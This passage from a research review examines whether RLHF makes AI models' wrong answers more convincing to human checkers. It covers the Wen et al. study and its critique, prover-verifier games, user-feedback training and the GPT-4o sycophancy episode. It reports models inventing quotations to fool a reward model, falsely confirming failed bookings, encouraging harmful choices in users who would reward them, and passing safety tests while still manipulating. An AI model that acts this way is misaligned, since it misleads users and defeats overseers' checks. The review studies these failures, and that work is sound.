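2. It has to support that answer with evidence it doesn't have, so it invents a quotation.
3. The reward model can't compare the quotation with the story, so a smooth invention scores as well as a real quotation, and better than a clumsy one.
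4. Training makes smooth inventions more common.

A reward model that doesn't see the story will give a right answer and a wrong one about the same score if their arguments are equally good, unless one answer is more plausible in itself. Training therefore strongly rewards better arguments but does little to reward correct answers, so on this task RLHF could do little except make the model more convincing.

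In ordinary RLHF, the reward model receives the same prompt as the language model. GopherCite is a partial precedent for giving the reward model less. However, its quotations were exact copies, so the language model could choose misleading passages but not make them up.

### Cut programming problems

The programming task had a milder version of the same fault. The code allowed 384 tokens for the problem and another 384 for the program. The critics added a marker to the end of each problem description, shortened the text to 384 tokens and checked whether the marker was still there. In roughly 30% of cases it was gone. (Their summary says about 35%.)

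They suggest two ways this could have made wrong programs harder to catch. A program longer than the length limit gets cut off and will probably fail its tests, so training may favor dense code. A model given only part of a problem may add branches to cover requirements that could be in the missing part. Both explanations would fit Wen and colleagues' finding that programs were less readable after RLHF.

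But the critics would be "somewhat surprised" if these limits explained most of the effect on programming. About 70% of the problems fitted within them in full. The reward also depended on running each program on two real tests, so it gave some information about whether the program worked, unlike the reward models for questions. When the critics tested the released SFT model on programming, it solved 35% of problems, close to the original figure, so the limits had not severely weakened it.

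### The rerun with the full story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll first reproduced the original training result for questions with the general reward model. The reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, as in the paper. They then made three changes:

- The model and the reward model both received the full story.
- Llama 3.1 8B, which can take in 128,000 tokens, replaced Llama 2 7B.
- The model had to reason before answering, where the original had answered first and justified the answer afterwards. The reward model also got new instructions.

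This time reward and accuracy rose together. Accuracy went from 49% to 72%, well above the roughly 57% possible with the shortened stories, and the model's answers became fairly evenly balanced between A and B. An appendix reports a rise from 36% to 70% during training. Since 36% is worse than guessing, that figure probably includes responses that ran out of space before reaching an answer, which the critics say were common early in training. If so, some of that rise came from the model learning to finish its responses.

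Any of the three changes could have helped, so the critics also ran a version with the new model and instructions but kept the old faults. The model again received shortened stories, and the reward model received none.

| Model and instructions | Story | Accuracy after training | Did reward rise while accuracy fell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Cut, and hidden from the reward model | About 50% | Yes |
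| New | Full for both | 72% | No |
| New | Cut, and hidden from the reward model | Little better than guessing | No |
| Original | Full for both | Not tested | Not tested |

Access to the story made a large difference to accuracy, as the second and third rows show. The critics' strongest result is that RLHF made the model much more accurate when it could find the right answer and the reward model could check it.

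The third row is a problem for both sides. The critics take it as a sign that the original result is fragile, because the result disappeared with a newer model or slightly more realistic instructions. They also write that the missing story was entirely responsible for the reward hacking in the original training runs, but their own experiment doesn't support that, because the reward hacking did not come back when they restored the fault. Testing the claim directly would require the setup in the fourth row, which can't be run on Llama 2 because an average story is too long for it.

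The new instructions may have mattered more than their place in the list suggests. They required the reward model to give wrong answers a low score and not to rely on quotations that didn't match the story exactly. They also said to the model in training that unverified quotations would count against it. If the quotation check stayed in place when the critics hid the story again, the reward model still had some information about the story and a direct reason to penalize inventions.

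The last column also depends on the critics' narrow definition of reward hacking, which requires accuracy to fall. In the original study, accuracy fell by only about two points. Wen and colleagues' hypothesis requires only that a model become more convincing without becoming more correct. The model in the third row barely did better than guessing, so it could still have become more misleading, but nobody tested this by showing its outputs to people.

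### What the critics did not rerun

The largest gap is the lack of a human study. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that a model must exploit its reward model before it can exploit people in the same way, so removing the first effect makes the second unlikely. This is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how convincing people would find the improved model's remaining mistakes.

Suppose raters approved 70% of its wrong answers, about the false-positive rate that Wen and colleagues found after RLHF with this reward model. At 72% accuracy, wrong answers that raters approved would make up about 20% of all outputs (0.28 × 0.70), compared with about 35% for the original RLHF model (0.50 × 0.70). Raters would accept fewer mistakes overall, even though each wrong answer was just as likely to be approved. New human judgments would be needed to find out whether the false-positive rate itself would fall.

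The critics also did not retrain the question-answering model with the task-specific reward model, though they see no reason why that version would avoid the problem. For programming, they ran only the small checks described above, and they did not separate the effect of the newer model from that of the new instructions. They attribute some of these gaps to limited computing resources, since each run with full stories took eight high-end processors about three days.

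The LessWrong version of the critique calls the evidence from these experiments "not comprehensive". The ICLR version calls it partial, but adds that the faults alone are enough to threaten the conclusions. That seems right for the question-answering task, because a test in which a model can hardly become more accurate can't show that RLHF favors persuasion over accuracy, whatever the results of a rerun.

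### The reply from the original authors

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll contacted Wen and colleagues before publishing, but the two sides did not agree. The critics therefore gave Wen and colleagues a section of the LessWrong post for a reply. The ICLR version shortens that section to one sentence.

In their reply, Wen and colleagues describe the study as a model organism, which in AI research means a system built to have a particular failure so that researchers can study it. They say they deliberately used flawed rewards to simulate flawed supervision, but never intended the models to deceive people. They did not instruct the models to deceive, train them on examples of deception or explicitly reward deception. They argue that using a reward a model can exploit does not mean intending the model to exploit it. Otherwise, anyone who trained a summarizer on a crude score like ROUGE would have intended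 the summarizer to exploit that score.

On the shortened stories, they reply that popular training software commonly truncates text. They agree that leading laboratories may have enough computing power to avoid this, but say many other companies may not. This is a better defense of truncation in general than of cutting this much text. Llama 2 could have processed much more of each story, and a company that found truncation had removed nine tenths of each document would probably fix the problem or give up on the task.

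Their defense of the reward model is stronger. They say they withheld the story to represent people who don't have time to check a long article. The task-specific reward model was also trained on the verdicts of human judges in an earlier study of AI debate, and the first author told the critics that those judges did not have the whole story either.

The critics answer that those judges had other help. Some could follow a debate between opposing sides, and a tool marked which quotations appeared in the story. Another reason for doubt is that Wen and colleagues' own raters had three minutes with the passage, a much smaller handicap than having no passage. A reward model that received a few relevant pages would have better represented a hurried reader.

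### What the paper told its readers

The critics mainly respond that Wen and colleagues presented their setup as ordinary practice. Wen and colleagues described a "standard RLHF pipeline" and behavior that emerges from "standard, innocuous practices", and contrasted their work with an earlier study that used "brittle rewards designed to be hacked". They also wrote that skeptics doubted misleading behavior would arise naturally, and offered their results as strong evidence that it does. Readers would have taken this as a claim about how developers normally train models. In their reply, Wen and colleagues defend a weaker claim, that RLHF can produce misleading models when the supervision is badly flawed.

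The critics also overstate their case when they say the setup resembles "I-Sophistry", the kind that researchers produce intentionally, because neither the rewards nor the data specified deception as a goal. The behavior can be defended as unintended whether the missing text was an accident or, as the reply maintains for the reward models, a design choice. But the question-answering pipeline is hard to defend as standard, because an accident would mean it was broken and a deliberate omission would not be standard design.

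The critics' further claim that Wen and colleagues' paper nowhere mentions the missing information is only partly true. A table in the appendix lists the inputs at each stage of training. For the task-specific reward model, it lists the question, the answer options, and the answer with its argument, but not the passage, which the model did not receive.

The information about the reward model was in print, but few readers could have learned much from that table. It also leaves the passage out of the inputs for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, even though the model did receive the start of each story in reinforcement learning. A reader who noticed the omission could easily have assumed that the table was abbreviated. The critics are right about truncation, because neither the table nor the paper's account of training gives the 482-token limit.

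### What survives

The human results stand. The critics did not question the raters' verdicts, the answer key or the rise of 18 to 24 points in false-positive rates. The reward models that shaped the language model's arguments had no access to the story, yet those arguments also persuaded people who had access to it. The critics' reproduction adds some support, because it confirms that the original code raises reward without raising accuracy.

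For question answering, the dispute is about why wrong answers became more persuasive. The study is good evidence that optimizing against a judge who can't check the facts can have this effect, but weak evidence that ordinary RLHF does, because an ordinary reward model gets the whole prompt and the trained model can usually improve by being right. The size of the increase is even less likely to carry over to ordinary RLHF, since the study's setup left the model little chance to improve that way.

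In the original paper's control experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded only right answers, and correctness on questions rose. This result fits the critics' account less well. If the control used the same shortened stories, the model must have had something to learn from. A gain of up to about five points would be consistent with the rough ceiling. A larger gain would mean that the openings of the stories, or the answer options, held more clues than GPT-4o's check suggests. The critics don't discuss this control.

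The programming version of the control matters more, because the false-positive rate rose much less when programs had to pass every test. If both runs had the same 384-token limits, the limits can't explain the difference, and the weaker two-test reward is the more likely cause. This makes the programming result the better remaining evidence that training on an incomplete check can mislead people, although the check was a rule imitating raters and the estimate comes from only ten students.

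Neither side has run the experiment that would settle the question. In that experiment, researchers would train a model that can process the full story, using a reward model that also receives the full story. Time-limited raters would then judge the model's wrong answers from before and after RLHF.

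## Other experiments on how well people spot errors after training

In 2024 and 2025, four other research groups studied how people respond to a model's outputs after training. Only one, at OpenAI, compared people's error rates on outputs from before and after training. People made more mistakes on the later outputs, even though the training used no human feedback.

### Training on right answers alone

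Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems. The model wrote out its working and a final answer, and a program rewarded it only if the answer was right. The starting model had already been lightly trained on mathematical writing, including human-written proofs and derivations, so it roughly corresponds to the SFT models in other studies.

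The model became much better at the problems, but the reward did not depend on whether its working was readable. Solutions grew longer because the model solved each problem in several ways. Late in training most of the text was unintelligible, though it still led to the right answer.

Contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution from the starting model and from the model after 3,000 and 7,000 training steps. They reliably told correct solutions from incorrect ones when judging the starting model's work, but became noticeably slower and less accurate with the trained model's. The paper shows their accuracy at each stage only in a chart, but OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports "nearly twice as many errors" after training. About half of the solutions were wrong at every stage, so guessing would give an error rate of 50%. If the contractors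 still did at least as well as guessing after training, their error rate at the start was probably no higher than about 25%.

The experiment was mostly careful. The researchers collected 15,983 judgments from 75 contractors, assigned them solutions at random and limited each person to four hours to prevent fatigue. They excluded four contractors who did no better than chance. They also balanced right and wrong solutions, so a change in the model's accuracy couldn't directly change the contractors' scores.

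One weakness is that the researchers used only problems for which they had both right and wrong solutions, so the trained model's solutions may have come from harder problems on average. Contractors' accuracy fell most on problems the model could not reliably solve.

The published error figure also combines wrong solutions that contractors accepted with right ones that they rejected. The contractors had to judge the whole solution, while the researchers seem to have classified solutions by their final answers, so they may have counted contractors as mistaken for rejecting faulty reasoning that led to a correct answer. The result is good evidence that the solutions became harder to check, but it doesn't show that the wrong ones became more convincing.

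That may be why the result looks worse than the control in Wen and colleagues' study, where rewarding only right answers raised the false-positive rate much less than the original rewards did. The tasks also differ, because a program has to run, which limits how strange it can become, while a mathematical solution can contain any steps as long as it ends with the right number.

So a model's outputs can become harder to check even when it isn't rewarded for human approval. Human feedback might even have prevented this problem, since raters would probably have marked down unintelligible text.

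### A remedy and its cost in accuracy

Kirchner and colleagues then tried to keep the solutions readable by training the large model, which they call the prover, together with a much smaller verifier. The verifier in their main example was about a thousandth of the prover's size, measured by the computation used to train each. Training went in rounds:

1. The researchers trained the verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using samples from the prover.
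2. They trained the prover in two roles. In the "helpful" role, it got the most reward for right solutions that the verifier scored highly. In the "sneaky" role, it got the most reward for wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly.
3. They added the new solutions to the verifier's training data, returned both models to their original state and began the next round.

A trick that fooled the verifier in one round would usually fail in the next. The researchers hoped that solutions a weak model could check reliably would also be easy for people to check, and the contractors' results support this. They judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately over the rounds, and by the end they were as good at judging these solutions as they had been at judging the starting model's.

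According to OpenAI, the method improved accuracy only half as much as rewarding right answers alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the final scores as about 60% with the verifier and 80% without it. Together, these figures imply that the starting model solved about 40% of the problems.

The results also depended on the verifier's size. When the verifier was about a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable and the solutions were poor and hard to read. When it was as large as the prover, the prover solved problems well, but its solutions were still hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that better training settings might have helped in both cases.

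Kim and Lee tried to avoid the loss by dividing the work between two models. A solver was trained only to get the right answer, and a translator rewrote its solution so that a small verifier could check it. The translator was required to keep the solver's answer, and did so 99.8% of the time.

| Model | Accuracy on school mathematics |
|---|---|
| Base model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
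| Their version of the 2024 method | 22.3% |

These models are much smaller than OpenAI's, so the two studies' accuracy figures aren't comparable. Kim and Lee also suggest that the older method may have done badly partly because it didn't let the model reason before writing its solution.

The study included no experiments with people. This gap matters because 43% of the solver's answers were wrong and the translator kept nearly all of them. The training penalizes translations that make a wrong answer look convincing to the verifier, but a clearer layout could still make errors easier or harder for people to notice.

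### The pilot that came closest to RLHF

Before their main experiment, Kirchner and colleagues ran a pilot in which ten contractors had one minute per solution. The contractors saw the solutions in order of training round, from earliest to latest, over about a month. The researchers note that practice or fatigue could therefore have affected the results.

The contractors did fairly well on the sneaky solutions but became less accurate on those from later rounds. The later solutions contained subtler mistakes. One, about buying paint, divided 1,150 by 400 and got 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it counted four gallons where three were enough. But the contractors may also have missed more errors because they were tired, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

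The pilot also included the study's nearest equivalent to RLHF, in which the prover had no assigned role and its reward was the verifier's score, whether or not the answer was right. Contractors' accuracy did not change significantly over three rounds.

This is weak evidence that such training is harmless. The comparison covers three trained versions of the model but not the starting model, and the order of the rounds could have hidden a change. The verifier was also trained on an answer key, so it could not have learned raters' mistakes.

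### Fewer unusable answers and more wrong ones

A model can also mislead people more often simply by answering more questions. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The questions covered addition, anagrams, the locations of cities, science, and practical tasks such as reformatting a schedule. An automatic system classified each answer as correct, incorrect or "avoidant", meaning the model hadn't really answered.

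Tuned models gave more correct answers than untuned models, but also more incorrect answers, because they avoided far fewer questions. The untuned models carefully refused only a minority of the questions they avoided. They often produced text that nobody could interpret as an answer, much as GPT-3 had responded to a request about the moon landing with more requests. The tuned models usually produced something that looked like an answer, but it was often wrong.

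The study, published in *Nature*, covers several kinds of tuning, and only seven of its 15 tuned models had been through RLHF.

| Tuned models | Main tuning method | Exact untuned version also tested? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat (three sizes) | RLHF, with extra safety training | Yes |
| text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5-turbo and two versions of GPT-4 | RLHF | No |
| text-davinci-001 and 002 | Supervised training on human-written answers and highly rated model outputs | No |
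| BLOOMz (six sizes) | Supervised training on many tasks | Yes |

The three Llama 2 pairs are therefore the most relevant to RLHF, though they combine it with supervised fine-tuning. The shift from avoiding questions to answering them incorrectly was smaller in the LLaMA family than in the GPT family. It also appeared in BLOOMz, which had no RLHF, so training a model to follow instructions is probably enough to cause it.

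Zhou and colleagues also asked people to check models' answers, in a survey they call S2. Participants, most of whom were not experts, marked each output as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. They often accepted wrong answers, and did not reject answers more readily as the questions got harder. The rate of this error was low only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams. Both are easy to check. With an anagram, for example, anyone can see whether the proposed word uses the right letters.

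The main article reports these errors by task and difficulty. It doesn't name the models whose answers people checked or compare tuned models with untuned ones. The survey is evidence that people miss many errors, but it can't show that tuning made them miss more.

The two parts of the study still point to a risk that false-positive rates alone would not reveal. Suppose that people accept 40% of wrong answers both before and after tuning:

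| Out of 100 questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 30 | 50 |
| No usable answer | 50 | 10 |
| Wrong answers | 20 | 40 |
| Wrong answers that people accept | 8 | 16 |

In this example, the tuned model is more useful and each of its errors is as easy to catch as before tuning, but its users form twice as many false beliefs.

### Satisfaction before the facts are known

People often can't check an answer when they receive it, and discover a mistake only after acting on it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *RLHS* by having 200 people shop with help from a chatbot. Each participant had a requirement, such as a screen with 8K resolution, and a list of items whose features were hidden. They could ask the chatbot about the feature or the price, then chose whether to buy something and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the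 requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, after which buyers chose whether to keep the item or return it.

The researchers compared two versions of Llama 3 8B. They trained the first on judgments made immediately after a conversation, and the second on judgments made after seeing a simulated outcome, such as whether the item had the required feature. A larger Llama model made both sets of judgments. The researchers call the first version "RLHF", but it used no human feedback, and in this experiment they used direct preference optimization instead of reinforcement learning.

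| Average result | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained on judgments after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the shopper | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The benefit score is −1 for buying an item that doesn't meet the requirement, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for buying a suitable item, with 1 for the cheapest suitable one.

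Shoppers' initial satisfaction ratings for the two chatbots differed by only 0.05, much less than chance alone could easily produce. The outcomes were very different, though, and for the first chatbot, the initial ratings had no detectable relationship with how much shoppers had benefited.

This is clear evidence that satisfaction can be a poor guide to accuracy, but weaker evidence of how well people spot errors. The participants could not see the features, so even a careful shopper had no way to detect a false claim. The experiment also used only ten shopping scenarios, with replies generated in advance, so a few unusually bad replies could have had a large effect on the results.

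The human experiment also didn't test Llama 3 without either kind of training, so it doesn't show whether immediate feedback made the first chatbot worse or the other training made the second one better. The researchers did find that immediate feedback reduced the benefit to shoppers as training went on, but a language model simulated those shoppers.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also doesn't measure whether the trained model fooled more people. It reports that training raised the rate of unfounded positive claims from 20.9% to 84.5% when the chatbot had no information about the feature, but an AI judge classified the claims. People took part only in two studies, of 1,200 and 300 participants, that tested how well the AI judge recognized misleading language such as empty rhetoric. Participants' agreement with one another beyond chance was only 0.03 to 0.18, and the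 AI judge matched the majority 70% to 90% of the time. These studies support using the AI judge, at least for clear cases.

### Persuasion trained on people's reactions

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used people's reactions as a training signal. British adults discussed a political issue with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them, and said how much they agreed with a position before and after. The researchers used 56,283 of these conversations to train a reward model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's opinion. For each turn of a new conversation, the chatbot generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

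Two open Llama models moved people's opinions 2.32 percentage points further when a reward model chose their replies. Supervised fine-tuning on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no significant difference.

The experiment has no false-positive rate because participants reported only their own opinions, not whether the chatbot's claims were true, and changing one's mind about a policy isn't an error in itself. An AI system with web search assessed the claims, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Selecting replies with the reward model reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points, while supervised fine-tuning raised it by 4.89.

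Optimizing for people's reactions therefore slightly reduced accuracy. The false claims may not have been what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the larger Llama model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The best predictor of persuasion was the number of checkable claims in a conversation, and the reward model increased that number by about one. People may have responded to the amount of evidence without being able to tell which parts were wrong.

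The comparison below includes the Wen study for reference.

| Study | Training signal | Raters | Time limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Reward models without the story, or two simple program tests | 35 people for questions, 10 students for programs | 3 or 10 minutes | False-positive rate rose by 18 to 24 points |
| Kirchner and colleagues, answers only | Right final answer | 75 contractors | 45 seconds | Nearly twice as many errors of both kinds |
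| Kirchner and colleagues, with verifier | Right final answer and a small verifier's score | The same contractors | 45 seconds | About as accurate as with the starting model |
| Kirchner and colleagues, pilot | Verifier's score alone | 10 contractors | 1 minute | No significant change between rounds, but a flawed design |
| Zhou and colleagues, survey S2 | Models not named | Mostly non-experts | None stated | Often accepted wrong answers; no comparison before and after tuning |
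| Liang and colleagues, shopping | AI judgments made before or after a simulated outcome | 200 online participants | None stated | Equal satisfaction at first, then 2.65 against 3.71 out of 5; no untrained model |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Predicted change in people's opinions | 27,605 British adults in the main test of this training | None stated; chats averaged 9 minutes across the study | Opinions moved 2.32 points further; participants did not judge accuracy |

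## Whether the false-positive findings apply to deployed models

The clearest evidence that RLHF raises false-positive rates comes from 7-billion-parameter models that Wen and colleagues trained on one task each. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are far larger, and their developers train them on many tasks with many kinds of reward. Concluding that RLHF also makes these products' mistakes harder to catch requires assuming that the two kinds of training are alike in four respects.

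| What has to be similar | The 2024 experiments | Leading models, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training signal | A reward model without the story, or two simple program tests | Human preferences, program tests, answer keys, written criteria and AI judges, in undisclosed proportions |
| Raters and their time | Freelancers with 3 minutes, students with 10 | Crowd workers and experts, with undisclosed time limits |
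| Optimization pressure | One small model trained against one fixed reward | More reinforcement learning, sometimes against a reward that changes during training |
| Difficulty of spotting errors | Two-option questions and short programs | Whatever users ask for, including long software projects |

### What developers reward

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI first fine-tunes them on answers written by people or by existing models, then uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and consistent with OpenAI's published rules for its models, and whether users like them. Human approval is therefore only part of the reward. OpenAI says the weighting of the signals shapes the model's behavior, but doesn't disclose it.

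Chinese developers have published more detail. In the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), Moonshot AI separates tasks that a program can check from tasks that it can't. Moonshot rewards K2 for matching known answers in mathematics and science, and for writing programs that pass tests. For creative writing and open-ended questions, K2 compares pairs of its own answers using written criteria (rubrics), some meant to prevent reward hacking. K2 learned how to judge answers from collections of preferences, so people's tastes probably still influence the reward indirectly.

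*GLM-5* (2026), Z.ai's report on its model, describes a mix of fixed rules, reward models and AI judges. Its developers consider the reward models efficient but easier to exploit than the AI judges, whose scores vary more. They put factual correctness before style because an answer with errors "can actively mislead the user, no matter how polished it may appear". According to the technical summary *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026), V4 judges its own answers on tasks that are hard to check, with little human annotation. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) also reports focusing on checkable rewards and AI judgments.

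These methods make the 2024 question-answering result a poor guide to current training. The reward models in that experiment had no story to check an argument against. Moonshot trained a separate judge to find factual claims that the supplied text does not support, and it also checks for outputs that falsely claim to have followed an instruction.

The programming result is more relevant because the reward was already an automatic test. False positives rose when the model had to pass only the two simplest tests. Developers who train models on real software projects also depend on the tests they have, which may miss important faults, so replacing human approval with tests helps only to the extent that the tests are thorough.

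*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) notes that open-ended requests often lack clean automatic checks, which is why developers use rubrics. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) says rubric rewards depend strongly on the quality of the judge, although its full title calls training "Robust to Erroneous Rewards". Even if training is robust to scattered errors, an AI judge that consistently favors confident answers, as many people do, could still teach a model to sound confident when it is wrong.

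### Who judges, and for how long

Developers use experts for some of this work. Moonshot's experts helped supply questions with known answers, and its data team wrote difficult instructions and rubrics. Z.ai uses answers written by human experts as examples of style, because training on a model's own outputs tends to produce wordy, formulaic text. Google uses Gemini to help with quality control, including in reward modeling, but it is unclear from its description whether raters see a model's criticism while they judge.

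Developers leave much else undisclosed. In its system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026), Anthropic says that it uses crowd workers from outside platforms to choose between answers, evaluate safety and carry out adversarial testing. The passage doesn't state the workers' expertise, how long they spend on each judgment or how their choices affect the reward. DeepSeek (2026) says in V4's model card that its research team produces the question-and-answer data for later training, partly automatically, and that a small portion may draw on user input. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra (2026), OpenAI attributes better alignment partly to changes in "grading during reinforcement learning", which could mean grading by people, programs or models. *Behold Mythos!*, a 2026 newsletter article from DeepLearning.AI, lists the training data and methods of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as undisclosed.

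Outsiders can't tell whether the people who now train leading models would catch more errors than the 2024 raters did. Human ratings can be unstable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, identical content received ratings across the entire scale. The paper suggests that people may have no real preference about routine answers and greetings. This random variation is less of a concern here than a tendency among raters to miss the same errors.

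How much time raters have also matters less than it may seem, because users have to catch a deployed model's mistakes. A chemist with an hour to check an answer might train the model to avoid an error that a hurried student would miss. But if the model still makes the error, the student has to notice it, perhaps in less than the three minutes that Wen and colleagues allowed.

### How hard training pushes

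Deployed models probably undergo much more optimization than the 2024 models did. Google, for example, says it increased the computation spent on reinforcement learning for Gemini 2.5. More training could increase or reduce false positives, depending on how much of it rewards being right rather than seeming right. Developers don't publish that proportion.

Some developers also change the reward as training proceeds. Moonshot keeps updating K2's judgment with results from tasks that have checkable answers, hoping this will also improve its judgment of other tasks. That could stop K2 from exploiting a fixed set of mistakes in the reward, which the 2024 models could do. But the updates come only from checkable tasks, so a trick that works only on open-ended questions might go uncorrected.

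Developers also try to limit known biases. Moonshot sets a maximum length for each type of task and penalizes longer answers, which should reduce the reward for padding. Such measures make a simple extrapolation from the 2024 models less plausible, but they don't show that people catch more of the remaining errors.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The strongest case from a commercial product is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI began releasing in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided the behavior was unacceptable. It changed the model's system prompt that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

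OpenAI had evidence of three kinds before the launch:

- **Automated evaluations** generally looked good, but none of those used to approve launches tracked sycophancy.
- **User tests**, in which a small number of people tried the new model, seemed to show that they liked it. These tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.
- **Expert testers** inside the company had spent time talking with the model. Some reported that its behavior felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't explicitly flag sycophancy.

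OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call". It has since promised to block launches over problems with a model's behavior even when user tests look good.

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which OpenAI had published a few days earlier, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

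The GPT-4o case is good evidence that people can approve of a model that its own developer considers worse, and that tests of user preference can miss the problem. It is weaker evidence about false positives, because OpenAI didn't publish how many wrong answers users accepted, and encouraging someone's anger isn't the same as persuading them of a false statement. The case also compares two versions that had both been through reinforcement learning, rather than a model before and after RLHF.

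### Users and hired raters

The thumbs-up ratings came from users, while classic RLHF relies on hired raters. Hired raters usually judge answers to other people's questions. They have written instructions, often compare two answers side by side, and work for a company that can check their judgments. Users rate answers about their own problems without such instructions, and may have just told the model what they hope to hear. An answer that agrees with them is likely to please them more than it would a stranger.

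Users do have the advantage that they may find out whether an answer worked, for example by running a program or following a recipe, while a hired rater can only guess. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up given immediately after encouraging advice is less informative, since the user hasn't yet acted on it.

The GPT-4o update therefore doesn't prove that hired raters cause the same problem. OpenAI doesn't say where its primary reward signal came from. If it came largely from hired raters, the episode is mild evidence for ordinary RLHF, because that signal had been limiting sycophancy. The update more closely resembles one of the 2024 experiments, in which the general reward model was trained on votes by Chatbot Arena visitors, who are also users.

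Developers have reasons to use feedback from users anyway. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) point out that it is free, allows continuous training, and suits companies that want satisfied customers and more use of their products. Carroll later co-wrote the critique of the 2024 study, but his doubts about that experiment don't extend to the risks of training on users' reactions.

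### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Williams and colleagues tested what might happen if a developer optimized heavily for such feedback. They started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a finished chat model, and had it talk with users simulated by other language models. After each round of conversations, they trained the model towards the best-rated ones and away from the worst-rated ones, then repeated the process. The training method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, uses separate good and bad examples, so it doesn't need two answers to the same question.

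The experiments covered four situations:

| Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|
| A user talks about a personal problem, such as drug use | Encourage the harmful behavior if that user would reward it |
| A user wants a booking, but the booking tool fails | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| A user is considering a harmful action, such as smoking | Make the user more likely to act, if this led to better ratings later |
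| A user asks about politics | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The booking task comes closest to a false positive. The user couldn't see the error message, so a false confirmation looked the same as a true one and earned a good rating. In one example, the error message included an instruction not to provide false information, but the trained model still confirmed a table for two at a rooftop restaurant.

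The researchers also trained models with users who mostly resisted manipulation. Even when only 2% of users would reward harmful advice, the model learned to recognize them from the conversation and behaved properly with everyone else. An average satisfaction score or a test with ordinary users could easily miss this behavior. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the trained models often did no worse than the original model and sometimes did better.

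Mixing safety examples into training barely reduced the harmful behavior but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using AI judges to remove bad conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but sometimes led the model to subtler manipulation.

No people rated these conversations, so the study can't show how often real users would be deceived. The researchers acknowledge that their simulated feedback doesn't represent users in every setting, but argue that a small minority who respond this way would be enough. User feedback was also the only reward in training, whereas OpenAI combined it with other signals. The study shows what such feedback can teach a model when used alone, and the GPT-4o update suggests that a milder version of this can happen in practice.

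### Fewer errors, each perhaps harder to find

A deployed model that is much more accurate than the 2024 models makes fewer mistakes for users to miss, but rewarding correctness doesn't necessarily make the remaining mistakes easier to catch. The rule for idealized training that Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia used in their work on sycophancy can illustrate this. Suppose that a model's answers are right, plainly wrong or convincingly wrong, that people accept every convincing error and reject every plain one, and that β, the weight of the drift penalty, is 1.

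| | Right | Plainly wrong | Convincingly wrong | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 40% | 10% | 20% |
| Convincing errors score 1, all else 0 | 43% | 34% | 23% | 40% |
| Convincing errors score 1, right answers 2, plain errors 0 | 85% | 9% | 6% | 40% |

In the last row, rewarding right answers cut the errors that people accept from 10% of all answers to 6%. But the false-positive rate still doubled, as it did without that reward, because convincing errors still score higher than plain ones. To bring the rate below its original 20%, the reward has to score convincing errors lower than plain ones, which requires a judge who can detect the convincing ones.

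This is only an illustration, but it shows how both sides of the argument can be right. A user who asks many everyday questions is better off with the last model than with the original, but a doctor who needs to catch the occasional mistake may not be, because the doctor will miss a larger share of the last model's mistakes.

Such a reader can run a program on extra inputs, open a cited source or ask a second model to look for faults. The people in the 2024 experiments had little help of this kind beyond being able to run the programs. But models now also do longer work that is harder to follow. Z.ai trained GLM-5 on searches that take many steps and in more than 10,000 software environments with automatic checks. A user who receives only the finished result may be unable to tell that the work failed, like the simulated customers who couldn't see that their booking had failed.

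### What evaluations in 2026 compare

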